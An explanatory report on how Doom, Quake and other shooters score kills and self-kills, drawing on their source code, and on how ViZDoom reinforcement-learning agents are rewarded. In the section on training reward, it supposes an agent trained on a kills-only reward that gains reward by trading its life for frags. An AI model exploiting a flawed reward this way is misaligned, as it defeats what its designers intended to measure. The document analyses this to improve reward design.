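# Frag scoring in deathmatch games and how self-inflicted deaths distort the reward of learning agents

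## Deathmatch and agents that learn from its score

A deathmatch is a shooting game mode in which players kill one another for points and return to play after each death, until a time or score limit ends the match. Each credited kill of an opponent is a frag. In Doom, the 1993 game that made the mode popular, players also lose a point when they kill themselves, usually by setting off an explosion too close. Since 2016, researchers have used Doom deathmatches to train and rank agents, programs that learn to play by trial and error. These agents kill themselves fairly often, sometimes because they play badly and sometimes because of the reward their designers used in training, and it takes some care to tell which.

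People were shooting one another over computer networks well before Doom. Pinchbeck (2013), in the chapter *Not if I Frag You First* of a history of Doom, names Maze War and MIDI Maze (1987) as forerunners, and notes that two programmers for Mattel's Intellivision console used the word "deathmatch" in 1982 for a bout of the game Triple Action Biplanes. The term therefore predates Doom, although Bethesda, the game's publisher, claims in *top 5 innovations of doom 1* that it originated there. Doom Wiki's *Deathmatch* makes the narrower claim that the designer John Romero coined the word in its present sense while he and the programmer John Carmack were building Doom's network mode, with Japanese fighting games as the inspiration. "Frag" is soldiers' slang from the Vietnam War for killing one's own officer, particularly with a fragmentation grenade. The earliest gaming use in Word Spy's *frag*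 is from an April 1995 newswire item about Doom. ZDoom Wiki's *Frag* suggests that Doom's developer, id Software, may have borrowed the word because the players in a Doom deathmatch are all marines killing fellow marines.

### How a match runs

A Doom level is a closed set of rooms and corridors, which each player sees through a character's eyes. Players enter, or spawn, at one of several marked starting points. The game normally picks a point at random, but ZDoom Wiki's *Deathmatch start* describes an optional setting that picks the one farthest from the other players, so that a new arrival has time to find a weapon before fighting.

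A player starts with 100 health points and, usually, a pistol. The level also contains better weapons, ammunition, medikits that restore health and armour that absorbs part of the damage. Hits reduce health, and a player whose health reaches zero dies, loses the weapons gathered so far and respawns, returning at another starting point with full health and the starting weapon. The match ends when time runs out or, on some servers, when one player reaches a set number of frags, called the frag limit.

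Most weapons in Doom can't hurt the player who fires them. In the copy of Doom's published source code hosted by Debian, the routine in *p_map.c* that traces a bullet's path skips the shooter, with the comment "can't shoot self". Explosions, however, can hurt the shooter. When a rocket hits something solid, it deals what is called splash damage to everyone near the point of impact, including the player who fired it.

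The size of the effect is easy to work out. Debian's *p_enemy.c* sets the strength of the blast at 128. The code then measures the horizontal distance from the explosion to the edge of each body nearby, subtracts it from 128, and takes the remainder off the health of anyone with a clear line to the blast:

damage = 128 − distance in map units

ZDoom, the modernised engine on which the research software runs, keeps the same default explosion strength and a linear fall in damage with distance, and according to ZDoom Wiki's *A_Explode* its explosions also hurt whoever caused them unless the level's maker switches that off. An explosion within 28 units therefore kills an unarmoured player with 100 health points. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) equates 128 units with three metres, which puts the fatal distance at about 65 centimetres. A rocket that explodes a metre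 and a half away leaves the player with 36 points, and a second at that range is fatal.

This matters because firing rockets at nearby walls is often good play, since an opponent beside a wall is easier to hit with the blast than with the rocket itself. Wydmuch and colleagues ran one competition track on a map of tight spaces where the rocket launcher was the only weapon, and they point out that the walls made it easy to kill both an opponent and oneself.

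### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a number as a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. It learns without being shown the right move.

Take an agent that stands in a Doom corridor with a rocket launcher. At each step it receives an observation, here the picture on its screen, and chooses an action, a combination of buttons such as turning left while firing. The game advances by one step and supplies a new picture together with a reward, say 1 if the agent's rocket has just killed an opponent and 0 otherwise. The rule that leads from observations to actions is the agent's policy, and training consists of changing the policy so as to raise the return. The return is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

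G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast a reward loses value with delay. *ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the Doom research platform of that name, set γ at 0.99. Doom runs at 35 frames a second and a rocket covers 20 map units per frame, so it takes one second to reach an opponent 700 units away. If the agent makes one decision per frame, a kill at that distance is worth 0.99³⁵, or about 0.70, of its full reward when the agent fires. A kill ten seconds away is worth about 0.03.

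Designers can stretch this horizon by making the agent repeat each action for several frames. With one decision every five frames, the kill ten seconds away is worth 0.49. Kempka and colleagues found that longer skips also generally made learning faster and smoother. A rocket fired into a nearby wall, however, explodes almost at once, so any penalty for the accident is barely discounted.

An agent learns what rockets do only by firing them. Trying actions whose value is still unknown is called exploration, and the usual method is crude because it relies on random actions. In their first experiment, Kempka and colleagues had the agent press buttons at random for the first 100,000 of 600,000 learning steps, then lowered the share of random actions to a tenth by step 200,000. Their agent faced a single monster and could not blow itself up. If an agent with a rocket launcher explores the same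 way in a narrow corridor, most of its random shots will hit walls. It may be penalized for many self-kills before it scores its first frag, and the quickest way to avoid further penalties is to stop firing.

Training proceeds in episodes, stretches of play after which the count of rewards starts afresh. A designer can end the episode when the agent dies or let it respawn and keep playing. Wydmuch and colleagues print a short sample program that does the latter, checking at every step whether the player is dead and respawning it if so, until the match is over. The choice changes how much reward the agent loses by dying. Suppose the rocket agent averages one kill per hundred steps, at a reward of 1 each. With γ at 0.99, the return from playing on indefinitely is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as one kill right now. If death ends the episode, the agent loses all of that return by dying, even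 though its reward contains no penalty for death, whereas it loses very little if it respawns at once.

### Why researchers chose Doom

When Kempka and colleagues built ViZDoom, learning agents had already reached human level at a set of Atari games from the screen image alone. Those games are two-dimensional and show the scene from outside. The group wanted a three-dimensional, first-person world, like the one a mobile robot would see. Earlier research on shooters had mostly given programs the positions of walls, items and enemies, which human players have to work out by looking.

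ViZDoom's developers compared seven existing shooters instead of writing a new game. Unreal Tournament 2004 gave them no direct access to the screen image and no control over the game's speed. They reluctantly rejected Quake III Arena, which had no scripting, and Doom 3 was large and complicated. The original Doom had open source code, free level editors and a large community. It could also render without a graphics card, and because of its age it ran extremely fast. At low resolution, ViZDoom renders nearly 7,000 frames a second on one processor core, some 200 times the speed of normal play, so the 21,000 frames of a ten-minute match take about three seconds. The neural network takes longer to learn from the frames than ViZDoom takes to render them.

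In ViZDoom's synchronous modes, the game waits for the agent's decision, so a slow learner misses nothing. The platform also lets researchers write their own scenarios, including the map, the rewards and the conditions that end an episode. The single-monster scenario gives 101 points for the kill and subtracts 5 for a missed shot and 1 for every action. An agent that hits with its first action scores 100, one that sidesteps nine times before hitting scores 91, and one that misses once and then hits scores 94. These numbers don't come from Doom itself. Kempka and colleagues chose them to make the agent kill quickly, preferably with one shot.

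The first version supported matches of up to eight players, and a later version supported up to sixteen. This multiplayer support made deathmatch competitions between agents possible. The agents had to play from the screen alone, although their developers could train them with extra information, such as the distance to every visible surface.

### Intention, score and training reward

Skilled play, the frag count and the reward are easy to confuse when training an agent for deathmatch. The designer wants skilled play, which according to Wydmuch and colleagues involves exploring the level, gathering resources, dodging missiles and shooting accurately. Nothing measures this directly. The scoreboard counts frags, which in the Doom competitions means kills minus self-kills. The agent receives a reward at each step of training, which need not be the frag count. Frags are rare for a beginner and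 often arrive long after the action that earned them, so designers commonly add small rewards for intermediate events. The result is called a shaped reward.

The competition organisers found that the score did not always reflect skilled play, and two rule changes brought it closer to what they wanted to measure. After the 2016 edition, they introduced a ten-second wait before each respawn, partly to encourage survival over "reckless killing". They also disabled crouching, because one team had gained a large advantage by programming its agent to hold down a single key.

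One rocket fired at a nearby wall is enough to make all three differ. Suppose that the agent and its opponent each have 100 health points and no armour, and that the agent respawns immediately if it dies. One scheme gives a reward of 1 per kill and nothing else. Another also deducts 0.01 for every health point the agent loses. Both schemes are hypothetical, but the damage follows from Doom's formula.

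| What the rocket does | Skilled play? | Frag count | Reward for kills only | Reward with health deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explodes 20 units from the opponent and 60 from the agent: the opponent dies, the agent loses 68 points | Yes, if costly | +1 | +1 | +0.32 |
| Explodes 20 units from both: both die | Rarely | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Explodes 20 units from the agent, nobody else near: the agent dies | No | −1 | 0 | −1 |
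| Explodes 60 units from the agent, whom the blast throws across a gap | Yes | 0 | 0 | −0.68 |

An agent rewarded only for kills can earn reward by repeatedly trading its life for a frag, even though its frag count doesn't rise. It also has no direct reason to avoid blowing itself up in an empty corridor. Deducting lost health fixes both problems, and the reward now equals the frag count in the two cases where the agent dies. In the last row, however, the two still differ. Expert players use the push of an explosion to cross gaps they could not otherwise jump, losing some health in the process. The jump doesn't change the frag count, but the second designer's agent is penalised for it every time, which will tend to train it out before the agent has discovered its use.

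Even a reward that matched the designer's intention exactly would not guarantee an agent that avoids shooting at walls. Wydmuch and colleagues attributed the self-kills in their competitions to imprecise shooting and a poor grasp of the surroundings, and they saw that certain wall textures made some agents fire wildly at nothing.

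## How games count kills, self-kills and team kills

An agent that kills itself with a rocket in Doom loses a frag because the game's own scoring rules subtract one. id Software released Doom's source code in December 1997, as Doom Wiki notes, and later released the code of several Quake games, so anyone can trace how a death changes the score. All of these games subtract at least one point for a self-kill. They differ in how they score team kills and in who gets credit when a player dies in lava or next to an exploding barrel.

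### Doom's kill table

The damage routine in Doom's code, found in Debian's *p_inter.c*, takes the victim, the amount of damage, the object that caused it (the "inflictor") and whoever is responsible (the "source"). When a rocket hits, the inflictor is the rocket and the source is the player who fired it. Armour absorbs a third or half of the damage, depending on its type, and the rest comes off the victim's health. With a full suit of the weaker armour, a player 20 units from an exploding rocket loses 72 points of health instead of 108, and survives.

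When the victim's health reaches zero, the damage routine calls a death routine and passes it only the source and the victim. Doom therefore scores who killed whom without recording the weapon. According to ZDoom Wiki's *Die*, ZDoom's death routine also receives the inflictor and the means of death.

In Doom, each player has a row of four counters, one for every player in the game. Doom Wiki's *Statistics driver* reproduces the record that holds them. When the source of a fatal hit is a player, the death routine adds one to that player's counter for the victim. Together, the rows form a table of killers and victims. Players who blow themselves up are both source and victim, so the routine adds the death to their counter for themselves, on the table's diagonal.

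When a death has no source, the routine adds one to the victim's own counter, under the comment "count environment kills against you". The comments in the code mention slime, barrel explosions "and other environmental stuff". Crushing ceilings fall under the same rule; Doom Wiki's *Crushing ceiling* notes that the game's printed booklets list them as part of the "dangerous Doom environment". Deaths in slime and deaths by one's own rocket are counted in the same cell, so readers of the table can't tell them apart. A death caused by a monster isn't recorded, because the monster is a source but not a player, and the victim's score doesn't change.

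The scores come from id Software's *wi_stuff.c*, which draws the results screen at the end of a level. If K(i, j) is the number of times player i has killed player j, the total for player i is

frag count = sum of K(i, j) over all other players j − K(i, i)

The comment beside the subtraction reads "JDC hack - negative frags", presumably for John Carmack's initials. Two lines just below it would have raised any negative total to zero, but the programmers disabled them. If they had left those lines in, a player with no frags could have died in slime repeatedly without lowering their score. ZDoom Wiki's *PlayerFrags* cautions that frag counts in ZDoom can also go negative.

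The sum also omits anyone who has left the game, so a player's total can drop when someone they have killed disconnects. EDukeWiki's *Frags* describes a similar table in EDuke32, a modern version of Duke Nukem 3D, and advises programmers to use the game's separate totals for this reason.

Doom's original code has no teams. The death routine doesn't check whether the players are opponents or partners in a cooperative game, so killing a partner adds a frag like any other kill.

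### Quake and the price of killing a teammate

Quake (1996) replaced the table with one running total per player. In the code of QuakeWorld, id's version of Quake for internet play, available from the DragonFly BSD operating-system project, the routine that prints death messages also updates this total. Killing an opponent adds a point, and a self-kill, such as an accident with a grenade, subtracts one. Players also lose a point if they drown, fall to their death, burn in lava, or touch the level's exit on servers where touching it is fatal.

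Players can also kill themselves by typing a command, for which QuakeWorld deducts two points, described in a code comment as an "extra penalty". The command returns the player to the map at once, so without the extra penalty it would have been an easy way out of a lost fight. The frag limit applies to the score after deductions, so every self-kill puts a player further from it.

In QuakeWorld, the score for a team kill depends on a server setting called teamplay. When it is set to 2, a player who shoots a teammate dead loses a point. The game may announce that the player "gets a frag for the other team", but the other team's scores don't change. The server logs the death as a self-kill by the shooter, so self-kill counts taken from QuakeWorld logs include these team kills. At other settings, a player who shoots a teammate dead gains a point, as for any other kill.

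Quake III Arena (1999) has a tidier version of the same rule. The damage routine in Debian's *g_combat.c* first checks whether the attacker and victim are on the same team. If they are, and the server has friendly fire switched off, the teammate takes no damage. The check doesn't apply to players who hit themselves, so an agent can still blow itself up on a server where it can't hurt its teammates.

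However, the code halves self-inflicted damage. It does this after calculating the explosion's push, "so rocket jumping works", according to a comment in the code. The player gets the full boost but loses half as much health. An explosion that would take 80 points off an unarmoured opponent takes 40 off an unarmoured shooter at the same distance, whereas in Doom it would take 80 off both.

Once a player dies, the game adds one to the victim's count of deaths, whatever the cause, and then changes the score:

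| Who caused the death | Change in score |
|---|---|
| An opponent | Attacker +1 |
| The victim | Victim −1 |
| A teammate | Attacker −1 |
| No player (lava, a fall) | Victim −1 |

In team deathmatch, the same change applies to the team's total. A team with five kills of opponents, one team kill and one self-kill finishes on 3 points. Using the suicide command subtracts one point here, without QuakeWorld's extra deduction. Deaths during the warm-up before a match don't count.

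### Who gets the credit

Knocking an opponent into lava with an explosion is a good way to kill them, but none of the three games gives a frag for it. The lava does the fatal damage and no player is its source, so the victim loses a point as if the fall had been an accident. Quake III Arena stores each player's last attacker, but the death routine doesn't use that information. Using it would help little, because the lava overwrites it the first time it burns the player.

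When a barrel explodes, Doom's code attributes the damage to whatever the barrel has stored as its target. According to the damage routine in Debian's copy, an object stores its attacker as its target only if it survives the hit. A player who destroys an untouched barrel with a single rocket therefore gets no credit for anyone the explosion kills, and each victim loses a frag. If an earlier shot damaged the barrel without destroying it, the player who fired that shot gets the frags, even if somebody else sets the barrel off. QuakeWorld treats the exploding box itself as the attacker, so the victim always loses a point and the shooter never gains one.

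This differs from the general convention as Giant Bomb describes it, in which a death from the environment counts as a suicide unless another player triggered it. In that case, the player who triggered it gets a frag and the victim loses nothing. QuakeWorld does follow the convention for crushing. A player who crushes an opponent gets the frag, one who crushes a teammate loses a point, and the victim's score drops only when no other player was responsible.

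A player can also kill another player by teleporting onto them, which is called a telefrag. In a later version of Doom's collision code, DragonFly BSD's *p map*, the arriving player is the source of 10,000 points of damage and so earns the frag. Invulnerability doesn't save the victim, because in Doom it blocks only damage below 1,000. But in QuakeWorld, teleporting onto an invulnerable player kills the arriving player, who also loses a frag.

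When one rocket kills both the shooter and an opponent, Doom and Quake III Arena count two separate deaths, so the shooter's frag and self-kill cancel out. If two players kill each other with separate rockets, each gains a point, since neither game requires the killer to be alive when the victim dies.

### Games with other rules

The size of the penalty varies. Red Eclipse's *Scoring System*, part of the free shooter's manual, lists a penalty of 3 points for a suicide or a death by map hazard, and 6 points for pressing the suicide key while holding a grenade.

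Other games distinguish kills from self-kills differently. Mega Man 8-Bit Deathmatch (MM8BDM), a fan game built on a descendant of Doom's engine, has two systems for deaths by hazard. MM8BDM's *Fragging Hazards* explains that a player who sets off an oil canister gets a frag for anyone it kills. If a player dies on spikes or in a pit during a fight, the opponent in that fight gets an assist frag. The second system is close to crediting the last attacker, which Doom and Quake don't do.

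In Daikatana (2000), John Romero's later shooter, some weapons poison or freeze their victims, who may die a little after the hit. The game then takes a point from the victim and gives the attacker nothing. It scores telefrags the same way. In a Bitbucket request titled *Make death via poisoning, freezing, or telefrag count as a kill*, a user complained that this was hardest on players already at the bottom of the table. The request's final status was "wontfix".

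Some games may subtract a frag for every death. A note in Facepunch's *Player:Frags*, on the Garry's Mod wiki, gives the change in the count as +1 for a kill and −1 for a death. Read literally, this rule penalizes being shot as much as shooting oneself, but the note is short and its writer may have meant only self-kills. TWHL's *Creating a Vampire gamestyle* (2003), a tutorial for modifying Half-Life, has a more drastic rule. It replaces one line of code so that the killer takes the victim's entire frag count and the victim drops to zero. A kill can then add twenty frags if the victim was leading, or none if the victim was on zero.

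### What ViZDoom records

Researchers who keep their own count can easily get the rule wrong. In Pogamut-list's *Game score VS Frags*, a user of Pogamut, a toolkit for programming game bots, describes adding one to the bot's frags for each kill and one to its deaths for each death. The count matched the game's score until the bot killed itself. The user's count correctly added a death, but it left the frags unchanged while the game deducted a point.

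ViZDoom provides these counts as variables that a program can read during play. ViZDoom's *Enums* defines FRAGCOUNT as the number of kills of players and bots (the game's computer-controlled opponents) minus the number of suicides, which is Doom's own rule. DEATHCOUNT is the number of times the player has died. KILLCOUNT originally included only monsters, but since version 1.1.5 it has also included players and bots, with no deduction for self-kills. PLAYER1_FRAGCOUNT to PLAYER16_FRAGCOUNT give each player's frag count.

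By these definitions, the variables change as follows in a match between players:

| Event | FRAGCOUNT | KILLCOUNT (since 1.1.5) | DEATHCOUNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent kills an opponent | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| An opponent kills the agent | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The agent kills itself | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| One rocket kills the agent and an opponent | 0 | +1 | +1 |

A program that reads only FRAGCOUNT and DEATHCOUNT can't distinguish the second event from the fourth, so it misses the self-kill when an agent kills itself and an opponent at once. A program that also reads KILLCOUNT can tell the two events apart. If the map has no monsters, KILLCOUNT minus FRAGCOUNT gives the number of self-kills. Researchers who want to penalise only self-kills have to do this subtraction themselves, because ViZDoom's *DoomGame* has a built-in reward for frags and a built-in penalty for deaths of any kind, but no separate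 penalty for self-kills.

ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments* lists a scenario called Deathmatch in which a single agent fights monsters in an arena for 4,200 frames, or two minutes. The agent earns different rewards for different monsters, and the scenario reports KILLCOUNT. Despite the name, there are no other players to frag, so its results don't measure frag counts.

### One match under four rules

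Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan play a deathmatch without monsters and finish with the kill counts in the following table. Each row is a killer and each column is a victim, as on Doom's results screen, with self-kills on the diagonal.

| Killer | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 11 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cleo | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A player's kills are the sum of the row without the diagonal entry. The deaths are the sum of the whole column, since in a match without monsters every death leaves an entry somewhere. Ana, for example, has 12 + 2 + 1 = 15 kills and 5 + 11 + 4 + 2 = 22 deaths. From these figures follow the scores under four common rules:

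| Player | Kills only | Kills minus self-kills | Kills minus all deaths | K/D ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **15** | 10 | −7 | 0.68 |
| Ben | 13 | **12** | −8 | 0.62 |
| Cleo | 10 | 10 | **+6** | 2.50 |
| Dan | 4 | 4 | +3 | **4.00** |

Each player wins under one of the rules. Ana and Ben spend most of the match killing each other. Ana has the most kills, but under Doom's rule her careless shooting cancels out a third of them, so Ben wins. His 20 deaths at the hands of others don't lower his score. Cleo kills less often than Ana or Ben but rarely dies. Dan hardly takes part but has the highest K/D ratio.

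A single death could change that last result. If Dan had fallen into lava once, his ratio would have dropped to 2.00 and Cleo would have won. If he had never died, his ratio would have been undefined because it would require dividing by zero. Kills minus all deaths always has a value. An ordinary kill adds one to the killer's score and subtracts one from the victim's, so the four scores would add up to zero in a match without self-kills. Here they add up to −6 because there were six self-kills.

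The size of the penalty, usually one frag, also affects who wins. If each self-kill subtracts p frags, Ana scores 15 − 5p, Ben 13 − p and Cleo 10. Ana wins if p is below one half, Ben wins if it is between one half and 3, and Cleo wins if it is above 3.

Who gets credit for a death can also change the result, even with the penalty fixed at one. Suppose that all five of Ana's self-kills happened when Cleo's rockets pushed her into lava. Doom would still count them as self-kills. If the game instead credited the last attacker and took nothing from the victim, Ana and Cleo would tie at 15, and Ben would drop from first place to third.

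## What a self-kill costs under each scoring rule

A player with a rocket launcher who meets an opponent in a narrow corridor must weigh a likely frag against a possible self-kill. Whether the shot is worth taking depends on the scoring rule and on what the player would lose besides points by dying. The formulas below are this report's own, not findings from the literature, and their probabilities are only examples. Forum posts, patch notes and server manuals show that human players respond to many of the same incentives, and that developers have tried to block some of them.

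### The value of a shot

Suppose that a rocket kills the opponent with probability p and the shooter with probability q. One rocket can do both, so the two probabilities may overlap. If a kill adds one point and a self-kill subtracts s points, the shot changes the shooter's score by an average of

p − sq

With p at 0.5 and q at 0.3, the rules compare as follows:

| Scoring rule | Average change in score | The shot pays when |
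|---|---|---|
| Kills only (s = 0) | +0.5 | p is above 0 |
| Kills minus self-kills (s = 1) | +0.2 | p is above q |
| Kills minus all deaths | +0.2 | p is above q |
| Red Eclipse's penalty (s = 3) | −0.4 | p is above 3q |
| K/D ratio | Depends on the ratio so far | p/q is above the ratio so far |

Under the K/D ratio, whether the same shot helps a player depends on their ratio so far. Ten such shots bring five kills and three deaths on average, a ratio of 1.67. Firing therefore tends to raise the ratio of a player with one kill per death and lower that of a player with 2.5.

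Points are only part of the cost, because the shooter also loses a life. Let L be the value of that life compared with a fresh one, measured in frags. Then

value of the shot = p − q(s + L)

and the shot pays if L is below p/q − s. In the example, that limit is 1.67 frags when only kills count and 0.67 under Doom's rule. With a three-point penalty it is −1.33, so the shot pays only for a player who would gain a good deal from dying.

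### What a life is worth

Dying costs a player time, and usually position and equipment as well. If a player scores f frags per second while alive and waits T seconds to respawn, the wait costs fT frags. Let A be the number of extra frags the player can expect from the present position, health and weapons, over and above what a fresh start would bring. Then

L = fT + A

Fearless Assassins' *enemy territory resources*, a player's guide to the team shooter Enemy Territory, similarly treats a life as a stock of hit points, ammunition and other supplies. Time and position are also at stake in each fight.

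A player who scores three frags a minute, or 0.05 a second, loses 0.25 frags of expected score during a five-second respawn delay. Just after respawning, A is zero, so L is 0.25, and under Doom's rule the shot in the corridor is worth 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.125 frags on average. If the player has since collected armour and ammunition worth another 0.6 frags, L rises to 0.85 and the same shot loses 0.055 frags on average.

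Holding fire can also lose frags when the opponent is about to shoot. Suppose an opponent who survives the rocket is certain to kill the well-equipped player. Holding fire then loses the player's whole life, worth 0.85 frags. Firing loses 0.055 frags for the shot itself, plus the value of a life if both players survive it. If the two players' chances of survival are independent, both survive 35% of the time and the expected loss from firing is about 0.35 frags, so the player should fire in this case.

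A life is also worth less as the match runs out. A player who dies three seconds before the end loses at most three seconds of play, however long the respawn delay, and has no further use for armour. L is therefore close to zero in the closing seconds, so under Doom's rule any shot with p above q raises the expected frag count.

### Paying in seconds

Some games add a time penalty for self-kills. In Halo: Reach, the suicide penalty adds seconds before the player's next spawn and also applies to deaths at the edge of the level, according to the guide *Respawn Settings*. For Slayer, the deathmatch mode of Halo 2, Halopedia lists a default respawn time of five seconds, with a further five for a self-kill and ten for killing a teammate.

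By the formula, a player who scores three frags a minute loses 0.25 frags to the extra five seconds, while one who scores a single frag a minute loses only 0.08. A time penalty therefore takes the most from the best players, unlike a point penalty, which is the same for everyone. To match a one-point penalty with time alone, a server would have to keep the first player out for an extra 20 seconds and the second for an extra minute.

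A delay after every death, like the one the Doom competition organisers introduced, makes players value their lives more but gives them no extra reason to prefer being shot to shooting themselves. Halo: Reach has a setting that lengthens a player's respawn time with each death, so later deaths take away more playing time than earlier ones, except near the end of the match.

### Being killed or killing oneself

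A player who is certain to die can still choose between a self-kill and giving the opponent the kill. That choice depends on how each kind of death changes the player's lead over the others.

| Scoring rule | Lead over the attacker: killed / self-kill | Lead over everyone else: killed / self-kill |
|---|---|---|
| Kills only | −1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Kills minus self-kills | −1 / −1 | 0 / −1 |
| Kills minus all deaths | −2 / −1 | −1 / −1 |

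Under Doom's rule, a player killed by a rival loses no points, but the rival gains one. A self-kill takes a point from the player's own score. In an eight-player match, a self-kill therefore sets the player back a point against all seven rivals, while being killed does so against only one. In a duel the attacker is the only rival, so the two deaths are equally bad.

If only kills count, a doomed player should always self-kill, since this denies the attacker a frag and loses the player no points. The same holds if the score is kills minus all deaths, because the player would have lost a point for dying anyway. Only an extra penalty for self-kills, beyond the points lost for any death, removes the advantage. In a duel, if being killed subtracts d points from the victim and adds one to the attacker, and a self-kill subtracts s points, a doomed player does better to self-kill whenever s is below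 1 + d.

Human players have worked out part of this table themselves. In *legit suicide?*, BuddyFriendGuy (2016) asked other players of the free shooter Xonotic whether someone knocked off a platform in space by an opponent should fire a rocket at their own feet. The fall would give the opponent a point, while the rocket would take one from the falling player. Halogene replied that the choice made no difference in a duel, but that in a deathmatch the self-kill lost a point relative to every other player instead of just one. Another player, SPLAT, preferred to do as much damage as possible when death was certain.

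Doom and Quake would count the fall as a self-kill. Daikatana has a similar rule, and the user who objected to it in the Bitbucket request argued that a point for the killer is worth much more than a point off the victim. That is correct in a match with many players, because an extra point helps the killer against every other player, while a deduction helps only against the victim, who may not be a serious rival.

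### One frag from the limit

A frag limit can make a self-kill worthwhile even when it is penalized, because the next frag may decide the match. Suppose a duel ends at 30 frags, the opponent has 29, and a player with 28 is about to die. If the opponent gets the kill, the player loses the match. If the player self-kills first and loses a frag, the score becomes 27 to 29 and the player needs three frags in a row to win. Between equal players, the chance of that is one in eight. With no penalty for self-kills, the player would stay on 28 and the chance would be one in four.

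Halogene's verdict on duels is therefore right for those decided on time but wrong at the end of one with a frag limit. For larger matches, Halogene allowed the exception only for players who could expect to score a couple of frags before the leader got the last one, and called it far-fetched. Smilecythe, another player in the thread, disagreed, having won several close games by denying the final frag to a player on 29, respawning, and scoring two quick frags from 28 "or from some relatively similar situation".

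### Rules against denial

Players also commonly kill themselves to deny opponents a kill in games where kills bring more than points. In Team Fortress 2, a medic who kills with a particular saw builds up a charge that makes a player temporarily invulnerable. Team Fortress Wiki's *Suicide* recommends a self-kill to deny the medic that charge. In Valorant, players earn credits for weapons and points towards a special ability by killing opponents. Stavropoulos's *VALORANT team suicides after losing pistol round to deny resources* reports one player's encounter with a whole team that killed itself to deny its opponents those rewards. The team gave up a round, but its members still gained ability points for dying.

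Developers can respond by penalizing the self-kill or by crediting the opponent with the kill. Valve tried both in Counter-Strike, where players buy weapons with money earned in earlier rounds. Valve's *Product Update* (2013) from September took away all of a player's cash for the round after a self-kill. In November, Valve's *Product Update* (2013) extended this to players who disconnected while still alive in official competitive matches. Patch notes on the Counter-Strike Wiki record a later change that dropped the fine and instead paid a living enemy the reward for the missed kill. A fine deters only players who have more to lose than their opponents stand to gain, whereas paying the opponent means that a self-kill no longer denies them the reward.

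Most other remedies also credit an opponent, but they differ in how they choose which one. *Cvar Reference*, the manual for an Enemy Territory modification called N!tmod, describes a setting that awards the kill to an enemy who damaged the player in the two seconds before the player typed the self-kill command. As worded, the rule covers only the command, so a player might still deny the kill with a grenade at their own feet. MM8BDM's *Server Settings* gives a default window of 15 seconds for hazard assists. A longer window makes it harder to deny kills but also rewards attackers for accidents they had nothing to do with.

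The space game Netrek had the same problem with players who quit under attack. In *Social Impact Tuning, Quitting While Being Attacked*, Cameron proposed giving the kill to the nearest enemy ship within a quarter of the galaxy's width. This would let players leave without denying their pursuer the kill, though the nearest ship might not have fired at them.

### Death as a refill

Respawning restores health and ammunition, so dying can benefit a player who has ten health points and an empty gun.

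Suppose that the player needs t seconds to reach a medikit and ammunition and can score nothing on the way. The walk costs ft frags. A self-kill costs s points and a wait of T seconds, and puts the player in the same condition. It is the better choice if ft is greater than s + fT, or

t > T + s/f

A player who scores three frags a minute gains one point every 20 seconds. With instant respawn and Doom's one-point penalty, this player should self-kill if the nearest supplies are more than 20 seconds away. QuakeWorld subtracts two points for its self-kill command, which raises the threshold to 40 seconds. With no penalty, the player should self-kill whenever the walk would take longer than the respawn delay. Better players have more reason to refill by self-killing, since they lose more frags for each second they spend walking.

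In a free-for-all, Doom's rule discourages self-kills, but a player loses no points for being killed by an opponent. A player with nothing left to fight with can therefore run at the nearest enemy, die, and respawn with full health.

Some players kill themselves to restore their health and ammunition, although the clearest accounts come from team games with objectives, where a lost frag matters little. According to the Team Fortress Wiki, a self-kill can be quicker than a long run back to base if respawn times are short, particularly for slow characters. An engineer may also self-kill to drop ammunition for a teammate. In *How often do you use selfkill?*, Rex asked Dirty Bomb players about the practice. Mustang mentioned doing it when the team had nobody to supply ammunition and no crate was within reach. Rex saw no reason to do it, since health and ammunition were easy to find and anyone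 who had damaged the player would get credit for the kill.

The older players in that discussion were nostalgic for Enemy Territory, where the dead return together at fixed intervals, called spawn waves. The delay T is then the time until the next wave, so a player who self-kills one second before a wave waits only that second. Sun_Sheng recalled using a 13-second first wave to appear with a mortar, fire two shots at known spots, self-kill and return as a medic. A player called montheponies once mistimed a self-kill in a clan match, missed the wave and had to wait for the next, on a 40-second cycle.

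Other players wanted a harsher penalty for self-kills. In *spawntimer*, a discussion started by Xinkk, Protekt1 suggested a minimum respawn time of five to ten seconds after a self-kill. Kendle replied that this would only change the timing. If the next wave were ten seconds away and the minimum were five, players would self-kill in four seconds instead of nine. A penalty long enough to stop them would defeat the purpose of having waves.

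Kendle was right about the timing but overlooked the cases in between. A five-second minimum raises the smallest possible loss from a self-kill by 5f, or 0.25 frags for the player in the earlier examples, so it deters only players who would have gained less than that. N!tmod's manual describes a more direct remedy, which is to restrict the refill itself. After a self-kill, server operators can return players with half of the charge that powers their special equipment, none of it, or whatever they had before. They can also forbid the command during a fight, or altogether.

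### Firing into a melee

In team play, a rocket fired at an opponent may also hit a teammate. Let u be the probability that it kills the teammate. Under Quake III Arena's rule, where a team kill subtracts a point, the shooter's own score changes by an average of

p − u − q

If friendly fire is off, u is zero. In Doom, and in QuakeWorld under most settings, a team kill adds a frag instead, so the value becomes p + u − q.

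The value to the team of firing a rocket into a hand-to-hand fight between a teammate and an opponent also depends on how the fight would have ended without it. Suppose the teammate would lose with probability r. In a match between two teams, staying out of the fight changes the team's lead by 1 − 2r on average. A rocket certain to kill both fighters leaves the lead unchanged, because the team kill cancels the frag, so the shooter should fire if r is above one half.

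The limit changes if the rocket is less reliable. Suppose it kills the opponent with probability 0.5 and the teammate with probability 0.3, independently, and the shooter is too far away to be hurt. If both fighters survive, they keep fighting as before. Firing then changes the lead by 0.2 + 0.35(1 − 2r), which is better than staying out of the fight when r is above about 0.35.

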